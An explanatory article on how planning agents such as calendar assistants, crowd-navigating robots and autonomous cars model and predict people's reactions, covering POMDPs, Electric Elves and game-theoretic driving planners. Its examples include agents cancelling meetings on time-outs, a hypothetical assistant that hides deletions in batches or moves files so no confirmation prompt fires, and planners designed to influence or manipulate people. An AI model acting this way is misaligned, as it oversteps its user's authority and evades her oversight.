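# How an agent can plan its communication and actions toward people as part of its own deliberation

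## What it means to include people in an agent's deliberation

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Many agents work among people, for example by handing parts to an assembly worker, answering mail or rearranging a diary. These people have their own wishes and beliefs, and they react to what an agent says and does. An agent can take those reactions into account while choosing what to do. Researchers in symbolic planning, decision theory, robotics and, more recently, language models have worked out several ways for it to do so.

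Deliberation is the reasoning by which an agent compares courses of action, before and while it acts. In their textbook *Automated Planning and Acting*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso place it at the core of the link between planning and acting. According to *What is an intelligent system?* (2020), an agent selects its actions deliberatively if it represents its goals explicitly, generates possible courses of action by predicting their effects, and applies some criterion to pick the best. A robot does this when it compares routes on a map and takes the quickest one. An agent is reactive if a stored pattern links each kind of situation directly to an action, as in a thermostat. Deliberation continues after a plan has been made. A survey by Félix Ingrand and Malik Ghallab, summarised in *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy* (2022), lists six deliberation functions: planning, acting,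 monitoring, observing, reasoning about goals, and learning.

Suppose an assistant manages one person's calendar. Its user has a weekly review with a colleague on Thursday at three, and a client asks for the same hour. The assistant can move the review to Friday, ask the user first, or leave the review where it is.

To compare these options, the assistant needs a planning model, which describes the possible states, the assistant's actions, and what each action changes. A state here records which meeting is in which hour and who knows about it. Moving the review requires a free hour on Friday; afterwards the review is on Friday and a notice is in the colleague's inbox. The assistant can use this model to work out a policy, a rule that gives its action for every situation it may face. One policy would be to ask the user, move the review if she agrees, and leave it alone if she refuses or has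 not answered by noon.

The awkward part is that the assistant cannot see the fact that matters most, which is whether the user wants the review moved. The usual formal tool for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model of step-by-step choice in which the true state is hidden and the agent acts on probabilities over states. A POMDP consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the probability of each observation the agent might then make, and a reward that scores the results. Write b(w) for the probability the assistant gives to the user having wish w, and suppose her wish stays the same while the assistant finds out about it. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

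b′(w) = P(o | w, a) · b(w) / Σᵥ P(o | v, a) · b(v)

where v runs over all the wishes she might have. The person enters through P(o | w, a): if she has wish w and the assistant asks in this way, how likely is she to write "yes", to write "no", or to write nothing? That term is the assistant's response model. Moving the review changes the calendar. Asking leaves the calendar as it was and changes b. In a POMDP both are ordinary actions, and the agent compares them by the reward it expects to follow.

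### Scenery, interface or participant

A designer can include the user and her colleague in the assistant's planning in quite different ways. One is to treat them as part of the environment and assume that nothing the assistant says or does changes their behavior. The assistant then takes it as given that the colleague is busy until noon and the user reads her mail at eight, and plans around these facts as it would around a timetable.

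A plan can include a person's actions without modeling how that person decides what to do. *Some essential skills and their combination in an architecture* (2016) describes HATP, the Human-Aware Task Planner, which computes shared plans with steps for both the robot and its human partners. HATP does not give the human a separate decision process, so it assigns people steps without considering whether they will carry them out. *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks with Explicit Reasoning* (2022) points out that the human and robot may therefore end up following different plans unless the robot communicates.

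An agent can also leave people out of its plan and reach them only through an interface. The assistant computes a schedule as if it were alone, and separate software shows prompts and collects approvals at points the programmers chose in advance. Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, argues that building agents able to work with people takes more than "simply adding user interfaces post facto". He observes that early AI left it to the humans to be "AI-aware".

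An agent can also treat people as participants whose responses it predicts within its plan. Each possible response is then a branch, and its probability depends on what the agent does. If the assistant asks the user now, she will probably not reply because she is giving a presentation. If it asks at eleven, she probably will, and the client can wait until then, so the assistant waits. It bases this decision on its prediction about her, so no programmer had to foresee the presentation.

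A harder case is an assistant with a fixed rule to confirm every deletion. It interacts with the user, and it may deliberate in the full sense about which files to delete. But it does not deliberate about interacting, because it follows a situation-action pattern that triggers a prompt whenever a deletion is pending. It has not compared asking with not asking, or predicted what the user will answer. An observer could check this from outside by changing something that should affect the decision to ask. For example, the assistant would still prompt the user if she were on a ten-hour flight.

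The designer did deliberate, judging that an unwanted deletion is worse than a needless question. In *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making*, Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan (2024) call such a system "human-aware" if its designer considered the interaction and decided that it needed no explicit model of the human. They reviewed 46 research papers and found that fixed assumptions often bring in information about people without the overhead of explicit modelling. This limits a system but worked in the scenarios those papers considered. The distinction between following a rule and deliberating about people is also less clear if the assistant's planner has information about the prompt. An assistant that gathers forty deletions into one request because it expects the user to stop reading after the third is deliberating about the interaction, even though the rule has not changed. An assistant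 that moves files to an obscure folder because moving them triggers no prompt is doing so too.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes Electric Elves, a team of software agents that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals for a research group at the University of Southern California. Each member had an agent called Friday. An early version of Friday learned from its user's answers which decisions to hand over to the user, but it then waited indefinitely for a reply while the other attendees sat in the meeting room. The researchers changed Friday to act alone after five minutes without an answer. One Friday then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because of a time-out, and another delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. A third cancelled a meeting with the division director. The researchers attributed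 that error to over-generalisation from training examples, which is a fault in learning more than in the hand-over.

In the replacement, Friday planned the hand-over by comparing whole sequences of steps, such as asking the user, waiting up to five minutes and then deciding alone, or asking, postponing the meeting to allow more time for an answer, and only then deciding. The first sequence is the old rule, which Friday now followed only if it was the best option given how likely the user was to answer by each moment, how good each party's decision would probably be, and how much the wait would inconvenience everyone else. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version made sensible decisions over months of round-the-clock use, though they were assessing their own system and were among its users. Some users still wanted guarantees that certain decisions would always come to them, so the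 researchers added constraints to provide these. Unlike a prediction, a fixed rule of this kind is reliable even when the agent's model of the user is wrong.

### What changes inside the agent

If people are to be participants, the agent has to account for them in its deliberation. *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2017) starts from the standard sense-model-plan-act cycle, in which an agent with a goal senses the world, updates its model of the world's current state and the effects of its actions, plans, acts, and senses again. The paper then revises each step for an agent with a human teammate.

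The other changes follow from the change to the model. The state, which used to describe the physical world, now also includes the mental states of the people involved: their task-relevant beliefs, goals, preferences and intentions, as well as their workload, expectations, emotions and trust. The description of each action must then include its effects on those mental states. For example, moving the review to Friday may also lead the colleague to believe that his project has become a lower priority. The model also needs rules for how people's mental states change without the agent's involvement, as they watch events and talk to one another.

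Sensing used to mean checking that an action's preconditions held and that the action had worked. An agent can't check a teammate's intentions that way, so it has to plan how to find them out, from behaviour or by other means. On this account, asking a person directly is one form of sensing. The calendar assistant can look up whether Friday at ten is free, and it can ask the user whether she minds that time. Both steps fill a gap in what it knows, but asking takes up her attention and may bring no answer.

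Planning now has to weigh what each action does to people's minds as well as to the world. In the paper's words, it must even consider "how to affect/manipulate such mental state". The purposes it describes are cooperative, such as behaving predictably so that a teammate can tell what the robot intends, though nothing in the cycle itself limits planning to them. The paper adds that teammates need to share only the necessary information, because human attention is limited.

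Finally, acting includes communication. An agent can communicate in words or by leaving a sign in the environment, as the assistant does when it puts a tentative hold on Friday at ten where the colleague will see it. Even the path a robot's arm takes toward an object affects what an onlooker thinks the robot is doing.

The agent uses two added components in these steps. The human model (HuM in the paper) lets it account for the person's part in the task, including what they want and can do. The human mental model (HuMM) represents the person's often mistaken view of the task and the agent, and lets the agent anticipate how its plan will look to them. Kambhampati later describes the human mental model as the person's model of the agent's goals and capabilities, and stresses that the agent only has approximations of both models. In the calendar case, the human model might record that the user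 guards her Friday mornings, and the human mental model might record that she thinks the assistant never moves anything without asking, so she wouldn't think to check.

The 2017 paper illustrates these parts with an invented search-and-rescue scene. A human searcher finds a victim and needs a medical kit. Her robot partner has one but is committed elsewhere. The robot knows that she does not know where to find a kit, so it predicts which hallway she will take, leaves its kit there and tells her. Later it borrows equipment from the other team without telling her, because it estimates that she is already overloaded.

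Chakraborti and colleagues also arrange agents on a scale by how much they model. The right-hand column applies the scale to the calendar.

| Type of agent | What it models | A calendar assistant of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-based | Nothing; simple behaviours run side by side and interact | Declines any request that clashes with an existing entry |
| Goal-based | The world, and how its own actions change it | Searches for a timetable without clashes and moves the review to the first free hour |
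| Proactive | Also other people's goals, abilities, preferences and knowledge | Estimates whether the user would want the move, and asks when it cannot tell |
| Social | Also what other people believe about and expect from the agent | Sees that an unannounced move would surprise her, and explains it or holds off |

An agent begins to include people as participants at the proactive level. At the social level, it plans around what they think of it, for example by choosing "explicable" plans that match their expectations.

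All this is a design, presented without a test of the whole. It shows where models of people should go but not how an agent can get them, which the authors call perhaps the hardest challenge. In particular, an agent cannot learn a person's view of it from observation alone and needs continued interaction. The framework that grew out of this work was also narrower in practice than the 2017 diagram. In *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022) object that it was made for a human who passively observes the agent and tries to make sense of its decisions. Their broader version lets the human act as well, and adds a true model of the task that neither side fully knows, so that either can correct the other.

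### Older roots and a new occasion

The idea predates the architecture and goes back to the 1970s, when dialogue researchers began to treat requests and statements as steps in a speaker's plan. Researchers working on "mixed-initiative" systems, in which both the user and the software can initiate actions, began to account for uncertainty about what the user wants. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook that read an incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then chose whether to do nothing, ask the user, or draft the appointment, based on the expected benefits and drawbacks. LookOut is a close precursor of the calendar assistant discussed here. Roboticists were writing about "human-aware" task planning by 2006. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*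 (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) used a POMDP to let a robot choose between physical work and speech within one plan.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models have reopened this question. The chapter is part of a report on AI agents by the research community around AAMAS, the conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. Agents built on language models can converse fluently, interpret instructions, explain themselves and use tools, but according to the chapter, fluency does not establish shared understanding, appropriate delegation or aligned incentives. A language model can produce a plausible account of what a person intends, yet fail to keep to it from one step to the next or to revise it properly when new evidence arrives.

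Their leading example is a personal assistant with access to its user's calendar and email. It may be acceptable for the assistant to reschedule a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting. If it asks for confirmation too often, it becomes useless, and if it asks too rarely, it goes against what the user expects. It has to decide when to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or hand over control, while accounting for late answers and actions that may already be under way. The same problems arose in Electric Elves, as Mirsky and colleagues note, and they criticise language-model researchers for overlooking the existing literature on agents.

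They are committed to that literature, and some of their evidence is weak. They cite the security incident that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed in July 2026, but a break-in is little evidence of whether an assistant understands its user. The point about fluency does not depend on that incident. A language model can write the same sentence, "Shall I move your review to Friday?", because it has weighed the user's likely answer or because assistants in its training data tend to ask such things.

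The chapter proposes that a language model suggest interpretations of what a person wants, while an explicit record keeps the evidence for each interpretation, how uncertain it is and how it has changed. It does not recommend returning to the older systems unchanged, because specifying models of partners by hand took a great deal of engineering. It also warns that guarantees proved for a formal model may fail when language is misread or a tool has unexpected effects. The chapter is a research agenda and reports no experiment in which the combination outperforms a language model alone.

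## Why people's reactions belong inside the plan

An agent has reason to predict how people will respond to its actions, even though this requires a model of them that someone has to build and that can be wrong. How well a plan turns out depends on what the people around the agent do, which depends in part on what the agent does. If the agent scores its options as though people would behave the same way whichever it chose, it gets the scores wrong and may choose a worse option.

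In symbols, let U(a, h) be the value of the outcome when the agent takes action a and the person does h. An agent that ignores reactions gives action a the score

Σₕ P(h) · U(a, h)

and an agent that includes them gives it the score

Σₕ P(h | a) · U(a, h)

Few people would dispute that outcomes depend on others, or that others react to what an agent does. But an agent that ignores those reactions does not always choose wrongly. Sometimes its scores are unaffected. For example, a colleague who is already on a plane will land at the same hour whatever the calendar assistant writes to him. Even when the scores are wrong, the same option may still rank first. Accounting for reactions matters in practice when they differ enough between options to change the ranking.

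### Merging into traffic

Take an autonomous car that needs to enter the next lane, where a human driver is slightly behind it. A completed merge is worth 10. If the car edges over, finds no gap and pulls back, the failed attempt costs 2. Staying put is worth 0. Suppose the driver yields nine times out of ten when the car edges toward her lane. Edging in is then worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−2) = 8.8

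and the car merges. Now give the car a predictor that puts the chance of yielding at 0.1 whatever the car does:

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8

Staying in its lane scores better than merging, so the car stays there. It gets the same result each time it replans, so it never merges.

The 0.1 could come from careful measurement. If drivers open a gap unprompted one time in ten, a car that records traffic from its own lane will arrive at 0.1, and more recording will confirm it. But this is the chance that a driver yields if the car stays where it is, and the decision depends on the chance that she yields if the car edges in. Because the car never edges in, it never observes how drivers respond when it does, and so it can't correct the error.

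A rough response model is enough to fix this, as long as a failed attempt does little harm. Edging in is worthwhile whenever the chance that the other driver yields is above one in six. But if the car could not pull back in time and a failed attempt scored −100, edging in would have an expected value of −1 even with a driver who yields nine times out of ten, and the cautious car would be right not to try.

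Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, describes the same behaviour in autonomous cars. Planners that treat other drivers as obstacles to avoid may never get onto a highway, or may get stuck at a four-way stop.

### The freezing robot

Robots that move among pedestrians faced this problem earlier. In the 1990s a robot called RHINO guided visitors around a museum in Bonn, and its successor MINERVA worked at the Smithsonian in Washington. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every such system before 2010 used a scheme called predict-then-act, in which the robot forecasts where people will walk and then looks for a path through the gaps.

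In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described what they called the "freezing robot" problem. When the surroundings become complex enough, this kind of planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless evasive movements.

Trautman and Krause argued that a robot gets stuck in a crowd mainly because its forecasts leave out how people will react to it. The further ahead the robot looks, the less certain it is where each pedestrian will be, until the regions where somebody might be cover the whole floor. But they argued that better forecasts of each person's path would not help much, even with less uncertainty. Suppose four people are walking abreast down a corridor toward the robot. Even if the robot knew the exact paths they would take if the corridor were empty, it would find no gap. In a real corridor, somebody turns a shoulder or drops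 back to let the robot through, and a forecast that leaves the robot out can't include the gap this opens.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) puts more emphasis on uncertainty, which it describes as one cause of freezing. But it accepts that perfect forecasts of each individual would not prevent freezing if the planner has no model of how people and the robot cooperate.

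The remedy is to forecast everyone together, robot included. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) writes this as a joint probability

P(f_R, f | z)

where f_R is the robot's future path, f stands for the paths of all the pedestrians, and z is everything the robot has observed so far. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, follows its own part of it until the next observation arrives, and then computes again. In human crowds people avoid one another jointly, so combinations in which the robot advances and the others shift a little can come out as likely. The catch is that the robot has now picked everybody's path as well as its own, and it is counting on the others to do their share.

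In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) tested a planner of this type in 488 runs through real crowds, to see whether it could get people to cooperate and whether their cooperation would help. Trautman concluded in his doctoral thesis of the same year, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, that a model of cooperation is critical for safe and efficient navigation in dense crowds, though he was judging his own method.

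A robot can also reduce freezing without modelling cooperation. *Frozone* (2020) computes the zone in which the robot is likely to freeze or get in a pedestrian's way, and turns the robot away before it enters. In tests, the robot froze less often than with existing collision-avoidance methods. According to the paper, however, the method cannot eliminate freezing unless people cooperate.

### The interaction as a two-player game

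Planners for cars have used predictions of people that range from very crude to very elaborate. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) lists planners that assume a driver will hold her current speed, learn a driver's policy from data, treat car and driver as teammates, or treat them as players with separate aims. Dragan's paper is useful because it derives several of these from one formulation.

She describes the interaction as a game between a robot R and a human H. The state x covers the physical world, the robot and the person. At each step the robot takes an action a_R and the person takes an action a_H, and each receives a reward:

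r_R(x, a_R, a_H; θ_R) and r_H(x, a_R, a_H; θ_H)

The parameters θ describe what each of them wants, and neither necessarily knows the other's parameters. Both rewards depend on both actions, which is the first premise of the argument. The sequences of actions over the planning period are u_R and u_H, the starting state is x₀, and the rewards added up over that period are R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H) and R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H).

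Dragan predicts the person using simpler assumptions, rather than assuming that the person solves this game. She rejects that assumption because the computation is intractable, because a game between players with different rewards usually has many solutions, and because people don't make everyday decisions that way.

**A perfect collaborator.** The easiest assumption is that the person wants exactly what the robot wants and both know it. The robot then picks both sequences of actions at once:

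(u_R*, u_H*) = argmax over u_R and u_H of R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H)

The robot plans the person's actions along with its own, as if it controlled both. She will depart from this plan almost immediately, so the robot takes one step, looks at what she did, and plans again from there.

*Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) tested this approach in an online game. Each participant moved a cartoon figure around a screen and worked with a virtual robot to clear five or six tasks as fast as possible. Either partner could do an ordinary task alone, but a joint task needed both of them there at once, so whoever arrived first had to wait. The partners could not communicate.

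Every participant worked with three robots. The fixed robot divided up the tasks at the start and kept to its share unless the plan broke down. The reactive robot replanned each time the person reached a task. The predictive robot replanned while the person was still on the way, using its estimate of where she was heading. For half the participants, the program told the robot which task the person had clicked. For the other half, the robot inferred the task from the figure's movement using Bayes' rule and was wrong about 27% of the time.

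The researchers recruited 234 people and analysed data from 196, after excluding 32 for failing attention checks and 6 because of an experimental error.

| Comparison | Time saved per round | Gain in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive over fixed | 0.52 s | 0.72 |
| Predictive, inferring the goal, over reactive | 0.47 s | 0.91 |
| Predictive, told the goal, over reactive | 0.69 s | 1.44 |

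Participants also preferred the predictive robots when asked to choose. The person and the robot ended up at the same one-person task 18.1% of the time with the fixed robot and 8.6% with the one that inferred goals. The robot that inferred goals was clearly a better partner than one that waited to see what the person would do, even though it was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The savings were fractions of a second, in a game where participants clicked on a target and the software moved the figure. Liu and colleagues curved the figure's path so that the inferring robot would sometimes guess wrong. More importantly, none of the three robots considered how the person would respond to its own moves, whether or not it adapted to her. The study is therefore good evidence for predicting what people will do, but weaker evidence for predicting how they will react to the robot.

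**A short-sighted collaborator.** Dragan next keeps the shared goal but drops the assumption that the person plans ahead. The person now does whatever looks best at this moment, given what the robot is doing:

a_H*(a_R) = argmax over a_H of r_R(x, a_R, a_H)

The robot plans over the whole period, with these responses built in:

u_R* = argmax over u_R of R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

Her example is a robot that hands someone a mug to put on a shelf. People take a mug in whatever way is comfortable right then, and may then have to twist an arm or change their grip at the shelf. The robot can't choose the person's grip, so it holds the mug out in a position where the comfortable grip is also a good one for the shelf.

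**A best response to the agent's plan.** Other drivers don't share the car's goal at all. Here Dragan gives the person her own reward and assumes that she takes the robot's plan as settled and does the best she can for herself:

u_H*(u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H)

The robot chooses using the same formula as with the mug, but with this new u_H*. It carries out the first action of its plan, observes what happens, and plans again.

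Dragan calls the interaction under these last two assumptions an underactuated system, which in control engineering means a machine with fewer motors than ways to move. A crane operator drives the trolley while the load swings below it on a cable, and can steady the load only by moving the trolley well. The person is like the load. The robot cannot control u_H directly, but it can predict how u_H changes with u_R and choose u_R accordingly. In the perfect-collaborator model, the robot chose both.

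Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, shows what this does to the calculation. Her planner improves the car's path bit by bit, by asking how the car's total reward changes when its path changes a little:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) · (du_H*/du_R)

The first term is the direct effect of the car's new path. The second is the effect through the other driver, which is how much she changes her driving multiplied by what that change is worth to the car. A planner that treats her as a moving obstacle sets du_H*/du_R to zero, which removes the second term.

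That derivative comes from the driver's own reward. At her best response a small change in her driving gains her nothing, so ∂R_H/∂u_H = 0. Differentiating this condition with respect to u_R gives

du_H*/du_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

She reacts strongly if the car's movement greatly changes what is best for her, and only slightly if departing from her preferred course would make her much worse off.

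### Testing it on drivers

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built such a car in simulation. They recorded people driving in the simulator and used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward that would explain how they drove. The car assumed that every driver it met had this reward.

Ten licensed drivers took part, using a steering wheel and pedals with a two-dimensional overhead view of the road. In the control condition, the car was rewarded for avoiding collisions and keeping its speed up. In the experimental condition, it was also rewarded for getting the human driver to do something specific. To slow drivers down, the car merged in front of them. To get them to change lanes, it straddled two lanes, and they moved into the free one. To get them to go first at an intersection, it backed up slightly, and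 they went. The planner found these manoeuvres by optimising the reward; nobody had programmed them. All three effects were statistically significant, though real drivers reacted less neatly than the model predicted.

So people did react to the car, and the model was accurate enough to predict the direction of their reactions. This doesn't settle whether a car drives better when it models reactions than when it ignores them, and accounts differ on what the study compared. Dragan summarises it as a comparison with a car that treats the person as an obstacle. In Sadigh's thesis, the control car differed in lacking the added reward term, so the experiment compared two goals rather than two ways of modelling people. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues from the same project does include the obstacle comparison. It shows one car that merges ahead of a driver because it expects her to brake, and another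 that treats her as an obstacle and merges behind her. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) report that planning with reactions was more efficient than treating the person as a moving obstacle.

Assuming one reward for all drivers is plainly too simple, since some are aggressive and some are looking at their phones. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), Sadigh and colleagues let the car find out which sort it was dealing with. They gave it a bonus for becoming less uncertain:

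λ · (H(b) − H(b′))

where b and b′ are the car's beliefs about the driver before and after her reaction, H measures how uncertain a belief is, and λ sets how much learning is worth compared with getting on with the drive. The car began to nudge toward the next lane. An attentive driver responds to that and a distracted one carries on as before. In simulation and with human drivers, the nudging car identified the driver's state more accurately than a car that only watched. This is also a way out for the merging car stuck at 0.1, which could edge over a little to see what happens.

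These experiments are about a decade old. Sadigh notes that they used a simple simulator with one human driver at a time and lacked the safety guarantees a real road would require. A car that plans to make people brake also raises the question of manipulation, which a later section covers.

### Is constant replanning enough?

A sceptic could say that an agent doesn't need to include people's reactions in its plan. It could instead make a simple assumption about people, watch them closely, and replan several times a second, so that its mistakes never have time to grow.

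In the study by Liu and colleagues, the reactive robot did not predict the person's next move, yet it improved on the fixed robot by about as much as the predictive robots improved on it. The predictive robots relied on a false assumption, that the person would behave optimally from then on, and did well because they kept correcting it. Each of Dragan's planners for cars and collaborators also benefits from replanning.

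But replanning only corrects mistakes that the agent's observations reveal. The merging car can recompute its options ten times a second and get −0.8 every time, because nothing it sees from its own lane contradicts the prediction. The frozen robot has the same problem. Trautman compared his cooperative planner with one that ignored interaction and one that only reacted, and found both alternatives inadequate. He argued that nearly every existing navigation algorithm behaves essentially like one of those two.

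Replanning can also send an agent back and forth. The *ICRA 2012 Tutorial* (2012), on motion planning, describes a robot facing a sliding door that leaves an opening on one side or the other. The robot heads for the opening, the door slides across, and the robot turns around. If the door moves at random according to a known rule, the better plan is to pick either side and wait there. The door isn't reacting to the robot, so the example supports the weaker point that an agent needs a model of how things change, not that it needs a model of reactions. When two people in a corridor keep stepping to the same side, each move does prompt the next.

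Replanning is enough when a wrong guess shows up quickly, is easy to undo, and leaves the good options open in the meantime, as in clearing tasks on a screen. It is not enough for a car waiting for a gap that will open only if the car moves.

### A game too large to solve

The opposite objection is that modelling reactions leads to a problem nobody can solve. If the car plans around the driver's reactions, and the driver anticipates this and adjusts, then the proper description is the full two-player game. Sadigh accepts this objection to the full game. The computation is prohibitive even with a finite list of states and actions, and she knew of no method for the continuous positions and speeds of real traffic.

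Even a car with unlimited computing power couldn't tell from the equilibria alone which one the driver has in mind. An equilibrium is a pair of plans, one for each player, such that neither player gains by changing only their own. At the merge there are at least two, one where the car goes and the driver yields, and one where the driver keeps going and the car waits. If each side picks the equilibrium that favours it, they collide.

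The best-response model avoids this by fixing the order of play. The car commits to a plan first, so the driver faces a one-person problem that normally has one best answer. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes this approach as a Stackelberg, or leader–follower, game. Sadigh's planner also looks only a short way ahead and stops at a plan that small changes cannot improve, so it runs in close to real time.

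A planner that looks only a short way ahead can miss manoeuvres whose benefits come later. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) therefore splits planning into two levels. One level solves a strategic game between the autonomous car and a human driver, and the value of that game guides a second, tactical level that works out the car's path. The method also allows for drivers who don't always make the best choice.

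The leader–follower model leaves out the possibility that the person is trying to influence the car. It assumes that she knows the car's plan and accepts it. Sadigh defends this assumption for short stretches of driving, where a person can extrapolate what the car is about to do, but says it would fail against an adversary. It could also fail with ordinary drivers. Someone who has learned that autonomous cars always back off may speed up to close the gap, which makes her the leader. The assumption favours the car because it lets the car move first. Sadigh writes that it is not even clear how to formulate the problem when several human drivers all react to one another.

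## What the agent must model about a person

Sadigh's car modeled every driver with one reward function, which was nearly enough for a few seconds of driving. An assistant that works with the same person for months has to track what she wants, and also whether she has the facts right, can do what the plan assigns to her, and has time to read a message.

### The parts of a human model

In Zahedi and colleagues' framework, a task model contains someone's beliefs about the objectives, the state of the world, and how the world changes by itself or after an action. An agent's model of a person must include at least these beliefs and the person's abilities. If the agent also has to decide when to interrupt the person and predict how closely they will check its work, it must model their attention and trust as well.

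| Part | What it records | What the calendar assistant uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | What she wants, and how much | Ranking the timetables it could produce |
| Beliefs | What she takes to be true, such as that the review is still on Thursday | Predicting what she will do, and noticing what she needs to hear |
| Abilities | What she can do, and what she thinks she can do | Giving her only steps that she will carry out |
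| Attention and workload | Whether she will see a message, and what reading it costs her | Choosing when to interrupt |
| Trust | How far she relies on the assistant, and for which tasks | Predicting whether she will check its work |
| Response model | How likely each reaction is, given what the assistant says or does | Comparing its own options |

Some of these parts are easy to confuse. Mirsky and colleagues call for separating lasting preferences from temporary constraints. If the user turns down Friday at ten because a plumber is coming, the assistant should not conclude that she dislikes Friday mornings. Zahedi and colleagues separate what the agent thinks a person can do from what it thinks she believes about herself. Suppose the user could approve a budget alone but thinks she needs the director's signature. The assistant can predict from her belief that she will wait for the director,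 and since she can actually approve the budget alone, it is worth telling her so.

Trust also has parts, and Mirsky and colleagues describe models that separate belief in a partner's competence from belief in its willingness to cooperate. For example, a user may think the assistant is able to find a free hour but suspect that it favours her colleagues' convenience. Trust is part of the person's model of the agent, which is covered in a section below.

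An entry such as "prefers afternoons" is of little use without its history. According to Mirsky and colleagues, a human model should record the evidence for each entry, whose belief it represents, and whether it is still current. The model should also indicate when its inferences about a person are too unreliable to act on.

### Prediction, explanation and response

Suppose the assistant has a year of the user's diary, and she had nothing scheduled before noon on 50 of the 52 Fridays. A model based only on those counts will predict an empty morning next Friday with probability 0.96, and such predictions will nearly always be right. But if a client asks to meet on Friday at ten, the assistant also needs to predict whether she would accept that time if the assistant proposed it.

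The assistant can't answer that from the count, just as the merging car could not work out from its traffic records who would yield if it edged in. Perhaps she keeps the morning for writing and would refuse. Perhaps her clients rarely work on Fridays, so nobody had asked before, and she would gladly accept. Both explanations fit the empty diary equally well. The model predicts her behaviour very well, but it can't predict how she would respond to something the assistant has never done.

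An explanation in terms of goals can apply to situations that have not yet occurred. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same divide in economics, between models that summarise behaviour and models that recover the preferences behind it. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation, so economists could not learn the effect of a lower tax directly from past data. They instead estimated what car owners want and simulated their choices under other tax rates. Rawat and Rust grant that summaries of behaviour are enough for some such predictions if the policy has varied sufficiently in the past. Similarly, an assistant that had already proposed thirty Friday meetings could predict the next answer by counting the earlier ones.

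Knowing her goal isn't enough to predict her response either. She may want the client meeting and still ignore the proposal, because she takes it for an automatic reminder or reads it after the client has given up. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the related question of what an AI system's observed behaviour leaves open about its world model (its picture of how things affect one another), and therefore about how it might act when the environment shifts. The assistant has the same difficulty with its user, since her reaction depends on her beliefs and attention as well as her goals.

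### Inferring a goal from a choice

To infer a goal from behaviour, an agent needs a rule that connects the two. A common choice is to treat the person as Boltzmann-rational: she usually picks the better option, and the more a mistake would cost her, the less often she makes it. Let Q(a, g) be the value of action a to someone with goal g. Then

P(a | g) = exp(β · Q(a, g)) / Σₖ exp(β · Q(k, g))

where k runs over all the actions open to her. The rationality parameter β says how reliably she picks what is best for her. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes ever closer to always choosing the best option. The agent then applies Bayes' rule, as the calendar assistant did with the user's answers, using P(a | g) as the probability of what it observed.

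Say the user moves a meeting from the morning to the afternoon. The assistant considers two goals equally likely at the start: she wants her mornings free, or she wants her afternoons free. Moving the meeting is better than leaving it by 1 under the first goal, and worse by 1 under the second. With only these two options,

P(move | mornings free) = e^β / (e^β + 1)

P(move | afternoons free) = 1 / (e^β + 1)

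The first is e^β times the second. Each further move of the same kind multiplies the odds by e^β again, so after n moves

P(mornings free | n moves) = 1 / (1 + e^(−nβ))

| Rationality parameter | After one move | After two moves |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

If the assistant thinks she plans carefully, two moves could be enough reason to start keeping her mornings clear, but if it thinks she often moves meetings without much thought, it should ask her first. With β = 0.5, it would need eight moves to reach 0.98. How sure it has to be before acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which the section on asking covers.

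The formula also treats the moves as independent given her goal. If she moved both meetings because of one dental appointment, the assistant counts that reason twice.

*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) gets the equivalent of the values Q from ordinary symbolic planning software. It measures how efficiently the observed actions use resources toward each candidate goal, then converts the result into probabilities with a Boltzmann distribution. Its temperature parameter works the opposite way to β, so a high temperature means a less reliable person. This method lets an agent reuse its own planning model for another person, as long as she sees the situation roughly as the agent does.

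### Goals and biases

A Boltzmann-rational person makes random mistakes, but real people also make systematic ones. For example, a user who underestimates travel time may keep booking back-to-back meetings across town. An agent that models her mistakes as purely random will treat this pattern as strong evidence that she doesn't mind being late. The obvious fix is for the agent to learn her biases together with her goals.

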